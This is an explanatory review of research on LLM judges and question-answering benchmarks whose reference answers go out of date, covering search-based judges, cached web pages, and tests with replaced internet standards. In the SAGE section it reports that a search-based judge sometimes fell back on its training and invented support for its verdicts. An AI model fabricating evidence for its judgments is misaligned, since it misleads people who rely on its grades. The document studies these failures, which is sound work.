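Maintainers could save effort by checking fast-changing questions more often than others, but models are poor at predicting which questions change fast. Piryani and colleagues asked six models to sort questions into their twelve classes, and the best model chose the right class 52% of the time. It was within one class of the right one 79% of the time, which may be good enough to set priorities but not to decide which questions to leave unchecked.

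### Adding dates

Storing a date with each reference answer helps maintainers see which answers need checking, though it doesn't correct the old ones. It also makes clear that the label applies only to that date. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) labelled 1,913 claims from models' answers to questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. Each label applies at a stated time, which the model checking the claim also receives. For example, the claim that calling an ambulance in Japan normally costs money is false as of 15 February 2026. If Japan introduces a charge later, the label will still be right for its date.

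The answers to 46% of the questions could change. Human annotation cost about $7.50 per claim, far more than an automatic search. Niwa and colleagues tested six models, and stating the reference time changed the scores of only some of them. Including the date in a judge's prompt may therefore have no effect.

The model being tested also needs the date. If the benchmark stores "China, checked in 2020" but asks for the most populous country today, a correct answer is still marked wrong. Putting the date in the question solves this, as in "Which country had the largest population in 2020?" TimeQA and TempReason, two benchmarks that *ViAdminShift* (2026) describes, also state the time in their questions.

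A year alone can be ambiguous, as in the question about Germany's chancellor in 2025. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* gives each question an effective year and tells models to read phrases such as "to date" as referring to the end of that year. Under this rule, the answer for 2025 is Merz.

Questions that specify a date need little maintenance, but over time they test knowledge of history instead of current knowledge. LiveSearch rejects any question that contains an absolute date because it is meant to test whether a model can find the latest value.

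### Removing questions whose answers change

For a benchmark that isn't meant to test current knowledge, the simplest remedy is to remove time-sensitive questions. Pletenev and colleagues built the EverGreenQA dataset to train a classifier that identifies them. It contains 4,757 questions in seven languages, mostly from users of an AI chat assistant. Linguists labelled each question "evergreen" (the answer stays the same) or "mutable" (it can change).

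Their classifier, EG-E5, is a small multilingual text model. On the 1,270 test questions, it had an average weighted F1 of 0.906, compared with 0.875 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.807 for GPT-4.1 and 0.637 for a random baseline. Weighted F1 is like macro F1, except that larger classes count for more. On FreshQA, with slow-changing and fast-changing questions combined, EG-E5 scored 0.848. That figure may be slightly too high because the researchers also used FreshQA to choose between versions of the classifier.

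EG-E5 wrongly rejected stable questions about twice as often as it wrongly accepted changeable ones. This is the safer mistake when cleaning a benchmark, but it removes good questions, such as one about the area of Liechtenstein. The classifier also rejected some questions that already had a date, including "Who was recognized as the best actor in 2024?" A maintainer who added dates to questions before running the classifier could still lose some of them.

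The choice of filter also affects how large the problem appears. EG-E5 marked 18% of a Natural Questions sample and 6% of a TriviaQA sample as mutable, while the selection step in *When Benchmarks Age* found 10.2% and 2.2%, respectively.

EG-E5 misclassified superlatives in both directions, labeling the most popular social network a permanent fact and the oldest currency a changeable one. The question about the most populous country is also a superlative, and even a careful human might have kept it. Under the EverGreenQA annotation guidelines, a fact generally counts as established if it has stayed the same for 20 to 30 years, and China had been the most populous country for much longer.

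## Judges that search the web instead of using a reference answer

Judging without reference answers avoids the errors that outdated references cause and the work of keeping them up to date. But the judge must then get its facts from its training data or the web. Its training data can't include changes that happened after it was collected, while a web search can find them if the judge runs one and the results are current.

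### Judging from memory

If a judge's training data ends in mid-2024, neither that data nor its prompt shows that Scholz has since left office. If the judge is given today's date, it may infer that he could have left, but it can't determine whether he won another term or who replaced him.

Some models also claim knowledge they don't have. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on dated facts fell to chance after the second quarter of 2021, but it claimed to know such facts until the first quarter of 2023. GPT-5's accuracy and its claims of knowledge ended in the same quarter. On the fact-checking benchmark *RealFactBench* (2025), GPT-4o scored 70.07% on items from before 2024 and 48.74% on later ones. The later items may have been harder, so the model's knowledge cutoff may not explain the whole drop.

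### How SAGE grades an answer

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SAGE*, have the judge search the web before it gives a verdict. Two of the three also developed DAFE. One language model does all the work, with a separate prompt for each task:

1. It writes a search query from the question alone, without the candidate answer.
2. A search engine returns up to three results, each with a title, a short extract and a web address.
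3. The model summarises what the results say about the question.
4. It compares the summary with the candidate answer and notes whether the evidence supports it, contradicts it or leaves the matter open. Badshah and colleagues call this step reflection.
5. It writes a new query to fill the gaps and repeats steps 2 to 4, for three rounds in total.
6. It reads all the summaries and reflections and returns True or False with an explanation.

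One question was when a pitcher last threw a perfect game in baseball. The candidate answer was Félix Hernández's game in August 2012, which was correct until Domingo Germán threw one in June 2023. The first search found Germán's game, and the judge marked the answer wrong because it was outdated.

The final prompt lets the judge use its own knowledge only if the evidence is inconclusive. The judge may then return True if it is confident that the answer is right. Otherwise it should return False or state that it has too little information. This rule favours outdated answers, because a judge that is confident from its training that the answer is Scholz can pass that answer when the search is unhelpful. Badshah and colleagues examined 100 disagreements between SAGE and human graders. In 13% of them, the judge had fallen back on its training and invented support for its verdict, and 32% involved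 reasoning errors.

### Agreement with humans, and results on FreshQA

The researchers drew 300 questions each from TriviaQA, NQ-Open, HotpotQA, FreshQA and AmbigQA (whose questions can have more than one valid answer). GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the answers and also served as judges. Three graduate researchers graded only the AmbigQA and HotpotQA answers. This table gives Cohen's kappa between their majority mark and each of three LLM judges: GPT-4o-mini without search, GPT-4o-mini with SAGE, and GPT-4 with the reference answer.

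| Answers from | Questions | Without search | SAGE | With reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | AmbigQA | 0.39 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | HotpotQA | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o-mini | AmbigQA | 0.38 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o-mini | HotpotQA | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | AmbigQA | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | HotpotQA | 0.27 | 0.69 | 0.76 |

SAGE did better than the judge with a reference answer on AmbigQA and worse on HotpotQA. Much of the benefit came from repeated searching. For GPT-4o-mini's AmbigQA answers, taking the majority of ten verdicts from memory raised kappa from 0.38 to 0.52. A single search raised it to about 0.65, one full round of SAGE to 0.74, and three rounds to 0.91. With a different search engine, Tavily, three rounds raised it to only 0.70.

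So SAGE was tested on FreshQA, but not against human graders. GPT-4 supplied the labels by comparing each answer with the reference answers in the snapshot of 18 December 2024. Its own kappa with humans on the other two sets was between 0.70 and 0.90. The paper gives each judge's agreement with GPT-4 and the share of answers it passed, which together fix the number of errors of each kind, as they did for DAFE. These are the results for all nine pairs of judge and candidate combined:

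| FreshQA | Judging from memory | SAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with GPT-4's labels | 64% | 80% |
| Wrong answers passed | 54% | 22% |
| Right answers failed | 14% | 19% |

Agreement increased more on FreshQA than on the other four question sets. Search results had not helped FreshEval, but its judge already had the current answer.

Some of the rise in "right answers failed" may not be real error, because the judge's evidence was newer than the labels. One FreshQA question is where the language-processing conference EMNLP takes place "this year". The reference answer, from December 2024, is Miami. Badshah and colleagues ran their experiments in 2025, when the conference was in Suzhou, and SAGE found the new location. If a candidate answered "Miami", a judge using the reference would pass it and SAGE would rightly fail it, but the table would count SAGE's verdict as an error.

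EMNLP moved again in 2026, from Suzhou to Hungary. If SAGE were now used to grade answers stored in 2025, it would probably mark "Suzhou" wrong, because its prompts have no field for the date as of which an answer should be judged.

Given the reference answers, GPT-4 marked only 35% of GPT-3.5-turbo's FreshQA answers correct, while DAFE's students marked 70.7% correct. The samples and answering prompts may differ, but the gap adds to the suspicion that the students marked outdated answers correct.

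### Searching only when the judge is unsure

SAGE needs ten model calls and three searches for each answer, which took about 26 seconds and cost less than half a cent with GPT-4o-mini. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, reduce this work by searching only when the judge is unsure. They measure uncertainty from p, the probability that the judge assigns to "True" rather than "False":

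U = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

U is zero when the judge is certain and highest at p = 0.5. The method then uses two thresholds, t₁ and t₂:

- The judge grades from memory. If U is at most t₁, its verdict stands.
- If not, the judge searches for the question, reads the top three results and grades again. If the new U is at most t₂, the second verdict stands.
- If the judge is still too uncertain, it declines to give a verdict and leaves the answer for a person.

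To choose the thresholds, the researchers run the judge on answers with known labels. The user sets α, the highest acceptable error rate among the verdicts that stand. The method picks the thresholds that let the most verdicts stand while keeping an upper confidence bound on their error rate at or below α. For example, if 200 verdicts stand and 30 are wrong, the observed error rate is 15%, and the upper bound at 95% confidence is about 19.8%. Those thresholds would be acceptable for α = 20% but not for α = 15%.

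The guarantee is that, with 95% confidence, at most a share α of future standing verdicts will be wrong. This limit applies to all standing verdicts together, not to each kind of answer separately. If 1,000 verdicts stand and 50 of them are on outdated answers, α = 20% allows 200 errors, so a judge could pass all 50 outdated answers and still meet the target.

The researchers tested four small judges on 2,000 questions each from TriviaQA, NQ-Open, PopQA and HotpotQA, but not on FreshQA. In every configuration, the average error rate was no higher than α. Searching greatly increased the share of verdicts that were kept. When Qwen3-8B graded its own NQ-Open answers at α = 20%, that share rose from 7% to 82%.

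The guarantee holds only if future questions and answers come from the same distribution as the labelled ones, the judge and the model writing the answers stay the same, and a search returns the same evidence as during calibration. Strictly, it also applies only to thresholds fixed in advance, but the main experiments selected them from the calibration data. Badshah and colleagues also give a corrected version that allows for this selection, but it is so cautious that the share of verdicts that stood in the NQ-Open example fell from 82% to 5%.

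### Facts that change after calibration

The researchers repeated the searches for TriviaQA and HotpotQA about three months later to see whether changing search results break the guarantee. The old and new top-three pages overlapped by only 47% and 40%, but the error rates stayed below their targets. At α = 20%, HotpotQA's error rate remained at 18%.

This shows that the method can tolerate different pages about the same facts. It doesn't test changes in the facts, because the labels and the judge's verdicts from memory stayed the same, and few TriviaQA answers ever change. When Germany gets a new chancellor, a correct verdict on "Scholz" becomes wrong, but the judge's confidence doesn't change. If the error rate is 18%, it would exceed a 20% limit once just over 2% of the standing verdicts became wrong this way. Recalibration could restore the guarantee, but would need newly checked labels.

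The labels may already be out of date at calibration. In the main experiments, a small language model produced the labels from the benchmarks' reference answers. One of the paper's examples asks which North African country's flag is just green, and the reference answer is Libya, which replaced that flag in 2011. The top search result described the green flag in the past tense, but a judge that accepted "Libya" would still count as correct.

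A judge that is confident in an old fact may never search. If its uncertainty about "Scholz" is below t₁, it passes that answer without searching, and it may also fail "Merz" without searching. Including recent changes in the calibration data would help somewhat, since the judge's confident errors on them could lower t₁. But a lower t₁ makes the judge search more often on all questions, including those about facts that never change.

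Evidence from models that answer questions suggests that uncertainty is a poor signal that a fact is out of date. Elbadry and colleagues tested whether it could identify facts that had changed since a model's training, using 3,511 queries and six models. Measures based on correctness, uncertainty and consistency scored between 0.49 and 0.56, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. A simple classifier trained on the models' internal activations scored between 0.80 and 0.93. The activations therefore seem to contain some information about which facts are likely to be out of date that the uncertainty measures don't capture.

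The method in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* could use such a classifier in place of U. The paper did test classifiers trained on the judge's activations, but they predicted whether a verdict was correct. Elbadry and colleagues found that the signal for outdated knowledge was almost unrelated to the signal for correctness, so those classifiers could also miss outdated knowledge. A simpler remedy would be to search whenever a question's answer can change, regardless of the judge's confidence. EG-E5, the classifier built with EverGreenQA, could select those questions.

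### Old copies and old pages

A web search may return an outdated version of a page, because AI search services keep copies of pages they have fetched and reuse them for later questions. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026) measured this reuse in services from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google between September and November 2026.

They chose 90 homepages that change often and asked each service to quote the words after a fixed line on the page. A quotation that differs from the live page isn't necessarily old, since the model may have misquoted the page or been unable to read it. They therefore used a control:

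1. They asked about the page once, so that the service might keep a copy.
2. Twenty minutes later, they asked again at the normal address (the test question).
3. At the same time, they asked at an address with a random tag added, which makes the service fetch the page again (the control question).
4. They compared both answers with their own fresh downloads of the page.

An answer counted as stale only if the control answer matched the download and the test answer didn't. The reverse, called a control miss, can't come from an old copy, so its frequency shows how often answers fail to match for other reasons.

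| Result | Anthropic | OpenAI | xAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stale | 20 | 10 | 12 | 17 |
| Control miss | 3 | 9 | 4 | 13 |
| Both matched | 21 | 43 | 23 | 7 |
| Neither matched | 44 | 28 | 51 | 48 |
| Unusable | 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Stale answers clearly outnumbered control misses only for Anthropic (p = 0.0005). xAI also had more stale answers than control misses, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.077). For OpenAI and Google, the two counts are too close to show a difference, so Google's count of 17 doesn't establish that there were 17 old copies.

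Anthropic's service also reports when it fetched each page. In 65% of its answers at the normal address, the copy was more than an hour old, and in 7% it was more than a week old. Chen and colleagues used these times to check their own method, which found only about half of the stale answers.

A second test avoided the problem of misquotation by asking for numbers that only rise, such as the length of a blockchain. On most of the eight sources, Google's typical answer was almost current, OpenAI's was about an hour old, xAI's about eight hours and Anthropic's about eleven. On the researchers' own test pages, OpenAI's service often fetched the new version and still answered from the old one.

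A delay of a few hours would matter for a question about a share price, or for the chancellor question on 6 May 2025, but not for most FreshQA questions. Judges in SAGE and *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* also read short extracts from search engines, and neither paper reports how old the extracts were. A developer whose judge reads full pages can reduce the risk of reading an outdated copy by adding a random tag to each URL, or by requesting a fresh copy where the service allows it.

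Old pages are probably a bigger problem than old copies of pages. A fresh download of a 2023 article will still name Scholz as chancellor. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* found that conflicting pages often mislead answering models even when the models have retrieved the right evidence. SAGE has no way to discount several sources that agree on an outdated claim. Its search results don't include a separate publication date, so the judge can tell a page's age only if the title, extract or address shows it.

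## Whether judges use dates when checking if a source is still current

A judge that finds an article naming Scholz as chancellor has to work out whether the article was still correct on the date the question is about. Shah, Kakade and Patel tested a simpler version of this task in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, published in November 2026. They gave judges answers that cited an internet standard and asked whether each answer was valid on a given date. Four recent judges almost never objected to an old document if it was current on the date in question. They had more trouble recognising that a newer document had replaced an older one, and missed far more replacements when an incomplete record listed the old document as still in force.

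### Four answers about internet standards

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes its standards as numbered documents called Requests for Comments (RFCs). An RFC doesn't change after publication, so a revised standard gets a new number. *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol* (Klensin, 2001), published as RFC 2821, set out the basic rules for sending email. RFC 5321 (Klensin, 2008) replaced it under the same title. An answer that cites RFC 2821 as the current email standard is outdated in much the same way as one that names Scholz as the current German chancellor.

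The publisher's index lists which RFC replaced which, with dates, so the researchers needed no annotators to label the answers. They drew 48 replacements at random from the simplest cases, where exactly one newer RFC replaced the old one and is still current. For each replacement, they wrote three answers and added a fourth from another pair of documents. The question always has the form "As of this date, which document specifies this title?", with the older document's title. The table uses the email standard, with June 2005 as an example of an earlier date.

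| Answer | Date in the question | Document cited | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stale | October 2026 | RFC 2821 | invalid, because RFC 5321 replaced it |
| Successor | October 2026 | RFC 5321 | valid |
| Earlier date | June 2005 | RFC 2821 | valid |
| Updated only | October 2026 | RFC 6810 | valid |

The stale answer and the earlier-date answer are the same, and only the date in the question differs. The last row is one of the study's other pairs. RFC 6810 describes how routers obtain data for checking the origin of internet routes. *The Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) to Router Protocol, Version 1* (Bush and Austein, 2017) updates it without replacing it. In *Definition of new tags for relations between RFCs*, Kuehlewind and Krishnan (2026) complain that IETF groups use the "Updates" tag for anything from critical fixes to optional extensions, but note that an update never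 makes the older RFC invalid.

The judge received the question, the answer, and the title, publication date and abstract of both the older and the newer document. The researchers deleted sentences that named the other document or mentioned the replacement, so the judge had to infer that the newer document had replaced the older one. In some conditions, the prompt also included a line from an amendment record giving the cited document's status on the date in question.

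### Why a high catch rate isn't enough

A judge could catch every stale citation without looking at the date. The table compares three rules that a judge might follow.

| Rule | Stale | Successor | Earlier date | Updated only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag the older document | caught | passed | false alarm | false alarm |
| Flag the older document if the newer one existed on the date in question | caught | passed | passed | false alarm |
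| Flag the older document if the newer one had replaced it by that date | caught | passed | passed | passed |

All three rules have a catch rate of 100%, but the top row's rule doesn't use the date, and the middle row's rule wrongly classifies every update as a replacement.

In a pilot, Qwen 2.5 32B, an open-weight model, flagged nearly every old document. Given only the texts, it caught 42 of 48 stale answers but also flagged 43 of 48 earlier-date answers, for a balanced accuracy of 49%, no better than chance. Adding two worked examples to the prompt, one of which showed the judge passing a correct answer, cut the false alarms on earlier-date answers to 5. The published scores imply that it still caught 43 stale answers. The model could apparently compare dates but didn't do so reliably without examples.

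A judge can also object to a stale citation for an irrelevant reason. Shah and colleagues therefore had the judge name the problem document and pick a reason from a list: replaced, not yet published, not applicable, content error, unsupported, or other. They counted an objection to a stale answer as a catch only if the reason was "replaced", and an objection to a correct answer as a false alarm about currency only if the reason was "replaced" or "not yet published".

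This made a large difference when the judge had little evidence. In the pilot, Gemini 3.1 Pro received some answers without either document. It objected to all 24 stale answers but gave the right reason for only 11.

The rule also changes the results for correct answers. With both texts, Gemini objected to 22 of the 48 successor answers, but never because it thought the document was out of date. The researchers suspect the question caused these objections, because it uses the old document's title while the answer cites a new number and sometimes a new title. Gemini handled dates well here, but a system that blocks every answer the judge objects to would still block those 22 correct answers.

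### Results with a correct record and without one

These are the counts for the four judges in the main experiment, each out of 48. "Texts alone" means the judge had both abstracts but no line from the record.

| Judge | Stale caught, correct record | Stale caught, texts alone | Earlier-date flagged, texts alone | Updated-only flagged, texts alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48 | 43 | 0 | 6 |
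| GPT-5.5 | 48 | 46 | 0 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 48 | 37 | 3 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 47 | 31 | 0 | 6 |

With a correct record, the judges caught almost everything, but a few lines of code that look up the document in the record would do the same. An evaluation with a complete record therefore reveals little about the judge. The record also reduced false alarms. Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Gemma no longer flagged any updated-only answers, and Claude flagged 4 instead of 9.

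The results from the texts alone are better evidence that judges use dates. GPT-5.5 flagged 46 of the 48 old citations as replaced when the question had the later date, and none when it had the earlier one. The answers and documents were the same both times, so the date must have made the difference. This suggests a recent judge would use an as-of date if FreshEval's prompts included one.

It is less clear how precisely the judges compared the dates. In the prompt that the paper prints for a stale answer, the question is about 1 October 2026, close to when the experiments were run. If most of the stale questions used a recent date, a judge could have scored well by being lenient about any question set in the past. Asking about RFC 2821 as of 2012, four years after it was replaced, would test for this.

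A study of court decisions also suggests that ordering dates is easier than recognising a replacement. *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (Zhang, Savelka and Ashley, 2025) tested five models on 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases in which the later decision overruled the earlier one. The models were given the full text of the later decision and answered questions rather than grading answers. When asked whether the earlier case had overruled the later one, which is impossible, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always said no. When asked whether the later case had overruled the earlier one, which was always true, GPT-5 said yes 75% of the time and Gemini 42%. Gemini answered "unknown" to 131 of those questions, so a habit of saying no doesn't explain its perfect score on the impossible ones.

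### How judges recognise a replacement

The judges seem to have relied heavily on how similar two documents looked. In 33 of the 48 replacements, the old and new titles were nearly identical. Gemma caught 29 of those 33 from the texts alone, but only 2 of the 15 with different titles. Claude caught 30 of the 33 and 7 of the 15. Every updated-only answer that a judge wrongly flagged also involved two nearly identical titles.

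Titles can't be the whole explanation, because the judges passed most updates with matching titles. The abstracts may also have influenced the judges. Among pairs with the same title, abstract similarity was typically 0.80 for replacements and 0.17 for updates, on a scale from 0 to 1. Shah and colleagues noticed this difference only after the runs, and too few of their pairs combine similar titles with different abstracts, or the reverse, to separate the effects of titles and abstracts.

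Similarity is often good evidence that one RFC replaced another. It would be weaker evidence for contracts, where an amendment may look nothing like the agreement it changes. Some of the apparent mistakes are debatable. All four judges flagged the citation of RFC 6810, whose update introduced a new version of the protocol. The index lists the older RFC as still in force, but someone who asks which document specifies the protocol might prefer the newer one.

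The judges may also have remembered from training that some documents had been replaced. In the pilot, Gemini gave 11 correct reasons without seeing either document, which is hard to explain otherwise. It is unlikely to have guessed from the age of the citation, since the published score implies no false alarms on the matching earlier-date answers. But memory was probably not the main source when the judges had the texts, because hiding the document numbers changed the number of catches by at most two out of 24 for Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude, although the titles remained visible.

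A judge can't know from memory that a document was replaced after the judge was trained. *HALLMARK* (2026), a study of models that check whether citations are genuine, found that performance dropped sharply on papers newer than the models' training data, though the false alarm rates of two Anthropic models hardly changed.

### When the record is incomplete

Real amendment records often miss replacements. To imitate this, Shah and colleagues removed 24 of the 48 links from the record at random. For the stale answers on those links, the record then listed the old document as "in force", although the judge still had both texts. They also tried three variations, which changed the wording to "no replacement recorded", put the line under a heading that called it an unverified note from an automated tagger, or added a warning that the record omits some replacements. The table shows how many of these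 24 stale answers the judge caught.

| Judge | Texts alone | "In force" | "No replacement recorded" | Unverified note | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

The email standard was among the 24. Gemini and Claude both caught the citation of RFC 2821 when working from the texts, but passed it when the record line read "in force". In most of the misses, the judge gave no finding, so a developer reading its output would see no sign of a conflict.

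All four judges caught fewer citations when the "in force" line was added to the texts, and each drop was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The drops also appeared with a second random choice of missing links. Gemini fell from 22 catches to 4, GPT-5.5 from 24 to 10, Claude from 19 to 12, and Gemma from 17 to 0. The two choices shared 12 links, so together they cover 36 different replacements. No judge caught a citation after the line was added that it had missed without the line.

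Trusting the record is understandable, because nothing in the prompt indicated that it was incomplete. The judges in Lee and colleagues' experiment also followed plausible false references much more often than implausible ones, and "in force" is a plausible status for any standard.

A record with missing replacements can therefore be worse than no record. Suppose a share m of replacements is missing, and Gemini catches every stale answer whose link is present and 1 in 24 of the others. Its catch rate is then (1 − m) + m/24. With only the texts, it caught 43 of 48 stale answers, or about 90%. The two rates are equal when m is about 11%, so a record missing more than that would lower Gemini's catch rate. The same calculation gives thresholds of about 7% for GPT-5.5, 34% for Gemma and 37% for Claude. These are rough figures from small samples, and they leave out the record's benefit in reducing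 false alarms.

### Rewording the record line

The phrase "no replacement recorded" is true even when the record has a gap, but it didn't restore the lost catches, so even a true statement can mislead a judge. The unverified label and the warning worked much better for Gemini and GPT-5.5, with statistically significant improvements. Claude returned to its text-only total of 17 catches under both, but with only eight to regain, the change fell just short of significance after correction (p = 0.062). Gemma improved little.

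False alarms also returned with the unverified label and the warning. Of the 48 updated-only answers, GPT-5.5 flagged none with the "in force" line, 10 with the unverified label, 8 with the warning and 8 with the texts alone. Gemini flagged 0, 4, 6 and 6, respectively.

For an updated-only answer, the "in force" line is correct, but it looks exactly like the line for a document whose replacement is missing from the record. A judge that trusts such lines less will catch more missing replacements, but it has to rely more on the texts, which it already found misleading for some updates. The warning makes "in force" weaker evidence for every document, so Shah and colleagues seem to overstate their case when they argue that a judge weighing the record against the texts would have no reason to flag more updates after the warning. A record that also listed updates might help more, because the judge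 could see how the two documents are related.

A warning was less effective in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026). Judges saw earlier scores for the text they were grading, which pulled their ratings towards those scores. Telling them to disregard the earlier scores didn't reduce the total effect, although it improved accuracy in an experiment on industry data. The RFC warning named a specific defect in the record, and the judge also had texts that pointed to the missing replacement. Either difference could explain why the RFC warning worked better.

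The researchers also added a reason the judge could choose from the list when the record and the evidence disagree, or when it can't confirm that the document is current. Gemini used it for 14 of the 24 stale answers with missing links, Gemma for 3, GPT-5.5 for 2 and Claude for none. The reply format therefore seems to have partly caused many of Gemini's silent passes. None of those 14 answers counted as a catch, but sending them to a person would still be useful.

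It may be simpler not to show the judge the record. A program can first reject every citation that the record lists as replaced, then send the judge only the texts of the rest. The study did not test this arrangement, but the published counts imply its result. With half the links missing, the lookup would catch 24 of the 48 stale answers and Gemini would catch another 23. That total of 47 compares with 46 when Gemini had the record and the warning. Gemma would benefit most, rising from 29 to 37, while GPT-5.5 would stay at 47 and Claude at 41. The false alarms on updates would be the same as when the judges see only the texts.

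### Verdicts that should change and verdicts that shouldn't

Changing the date in a question while keeping everything else the same is one case of a more general test. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, define two measures for a judge whose input someone has edited:

- S is the share of irrelevant edits after which the verdict stays the same.
- R is the share of relevant edits after which the verdict changes.

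S and R are both needed to evaluate a judge. A judge that passes every answer has S = 1 and R = 0, and one that changes its verdict after every edit has S = 0 and R = 1. Averaging S and R would give both of these useless judges a score of 0.5.

Chen and colleagues applied the measures to scientific sentences that may claim more than their evidence supports. Relevant edits included changing "some" to "all" and deleting a word such as "may". Irrelevant edits changed the formatting, clause order or formality. Three people checked whether each edit changed how much the sentence claimed, which left 246 relevant edits and 96 irrelevant ones. Across seven judges, the average S was 0.945 and the average R was 0.319.

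S is high partly because the researchers took each judge's graded scores and chose the cutoff between verdicts so that S would be at least 0.90. The finding is that R was low at that level of stability, ranging from 0.093 for Llama 4 Scout to 0.561 for Claude Haiku 4.5. On average, judges changed their verdict on 44.5% of the sentences with a stronger quantifier but only 21.0% of those that had lost a hedge. A score can also move without crossing the cutoff, so a small response may not change the verdict.

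In the RFC study, moving the question's date from before an RFC was replaced to after is a relevant edit, so the counts from the texts alone give a rough R for dates. GPT-5.5 changed its finding on 46 of 48 pairs (0.96), Gemini on 43 (0.90) and Gemma on 31 (0.65). Claude changed its finding on between 34 and 40, depending on whether its three false alarms were on documents it also caught. In the pilot, Qwen 2.5 32B changed its finding on at most 11 of 48 pairs (0.23), even though it caught more stale answers than Claude did in the main experiment.

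These values aren't directly comparable with the 0.319 because the judges and tasks were different. The RFC judge had instructions to check validity on a particular date, and both documents had their publication dates attached. A missing "may" in a scientific sentence is much easier to overlook. Still, we can evidently infer little about a judge's sensitivity to one kind of change from its sensitivity to another, so developers who care about outdated answers need to test date changes specifically.

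The RFC study has no matching measure of S for dates. One could move the question about RFC 2821 from 2005 to 2006, when the same document was current, and check that the verdict stays the same. Chen and colleagues write that, as far as they know, no earlier evaluation of judges measured sensitivity to relevant edits. But *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), a tool for testing judges, also checks whether scores stay stable when an edit preserves the meaning and change when it doesn't.

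### From documents to facts

The evidence on dates comes from one collection of documents, with 48 replacements and only 24 missing links in each version of the damaged record. Small changes in the sample can change the results a lot. Claude kept 10 of its 11 catches of missing links in the pilot but lost 8 of 17 in the main experiment, mostly because different links were missing. The differences between judges are therefore less certain than the finding that all four relied on the record.

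Shah and colleagues also tried the test on Indian rooftop-solar regulations, but the AI-built answer key failed their quality checks. Human reviewers disagreed with the key's outcome in 18 of 60 cases. Reviewers also judged that 5 of 34 randomly sampled links in the AI-extracted amendment record were not changes. Real records can therefore contain false replacements as well as gaps, and the RFC experiment tested only gaps.

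The judges also read abstracts rather than full documents, and every outdated citation was to a document that a single newer one had completely replaced. A law that several later acts have partly amended would be harder to check.

FreshQA asks about facts rather than documents, and a fact can stay true after the document that states it is no longer current. The prompt shown in the paper cites RFC 6312, published in July 2011. A month later, *Mobile Networks Considerations for IPv6 Deployment* (Koodli, 2011) replaced it as RFC 6342 because of a publishing error, and the two abstracts in the prompt are identical. An answer that used the old document to explain IPv6 on mobile networks could be correct even though its citation is out of date. A judge checking facts would have to decide whether the replacement changed the claim.

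Facts may be easier to judge in other ways. An article from June 2025 that names Merz as chancellor contradicts one from 2024 that names Scholz, and a judge with both articles and their dates doesn't have to infer from similar titles that one source replaced another. The judges' good results on earlier dates suggest that they could then accept Scholz for a question about March 2025 and reject him for one about November 2026.

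## Benchmarks that label outdated answers separately from wrong ones

FreshQA grades each answer as either correct or incorrect, which doesn't show whether a system needs newer information or is inventing answers. A third label for outdated answers can separate the two problems if the benchmark also stores the old answer.

Nakshatri, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Facts Change*, use such a label in evolveQA, a benchmark about changes to cloud services and disease outbreaks. On its questions about Microsoft's Azure cloud service, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 3.1 8B had almost the same accuracy, 18.7% and 17.6%. But 48.8% of Scout's answers were outdated and 33.0% were wrong in some other way, while for Llama 3.1 8B the shares were 34.6% and 47.9%. (Scout's set had a few more questions because its training data is more recent.)

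Labeling an answer outdated doesn't always show how to fix the model. evolveQA takes its current answers only from documents older than the model's knowledge cutoff, so the model may well have seen the new value in training. When models had given an outdated answer, they picked the current one from a multiple-choice list 32% to 45% of the time, depending on the source. Some of these picks were surely lucky guesses. Others suggest that the model had learned the new fact but recalled the old one. If so, more recent training data might not help much.

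### A judge that sees both answers

*Stale-Document Poisoning*, from September 2026, gives the most detailed account of how well a judge applies a third label, for outdated answers. Its 317 questions concern advice or rules that have changed: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in online platform policies. For example, in 2024 the US Supreme Court overruled its *Chevron* decision, which had made courts defer to federal agencies for four decades.

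The judge receives both the current and the outdated answer, so it doesn't need the date the law changed. Its third label, "unclear", has to cover every response that matches neither answer, so it presumably applies to both invented answers and refusals.

In the human check described earlier, the judge matched 92.5% of the final labels, although the two students had at first agreed on only 76% of responses. At most one student can have been right about each disputed response, so on average their initial labels matched at most 88% of the final ones. The judge did better than the average student, but the labels are evidently hard to apply.

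| Final human label | Judge: superseded | Judge: unclear | Judge: timely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superseded (72) | 67 | 4 | 1 |
| Unclear (31) | 0 | 23 | 8 |
| Timely (97) | 1 | 1 | 95 |

The judge labeled only one of the 72 stale answers as timely and wrongly flagged 2 of the 97 timely ones. The true miss rate could still be as high as about 6% at the 95% confidence level. It did much worse on unclear responses, labeling 8 of 31 as timely, which made the answering models look slightly more accurate than they were.

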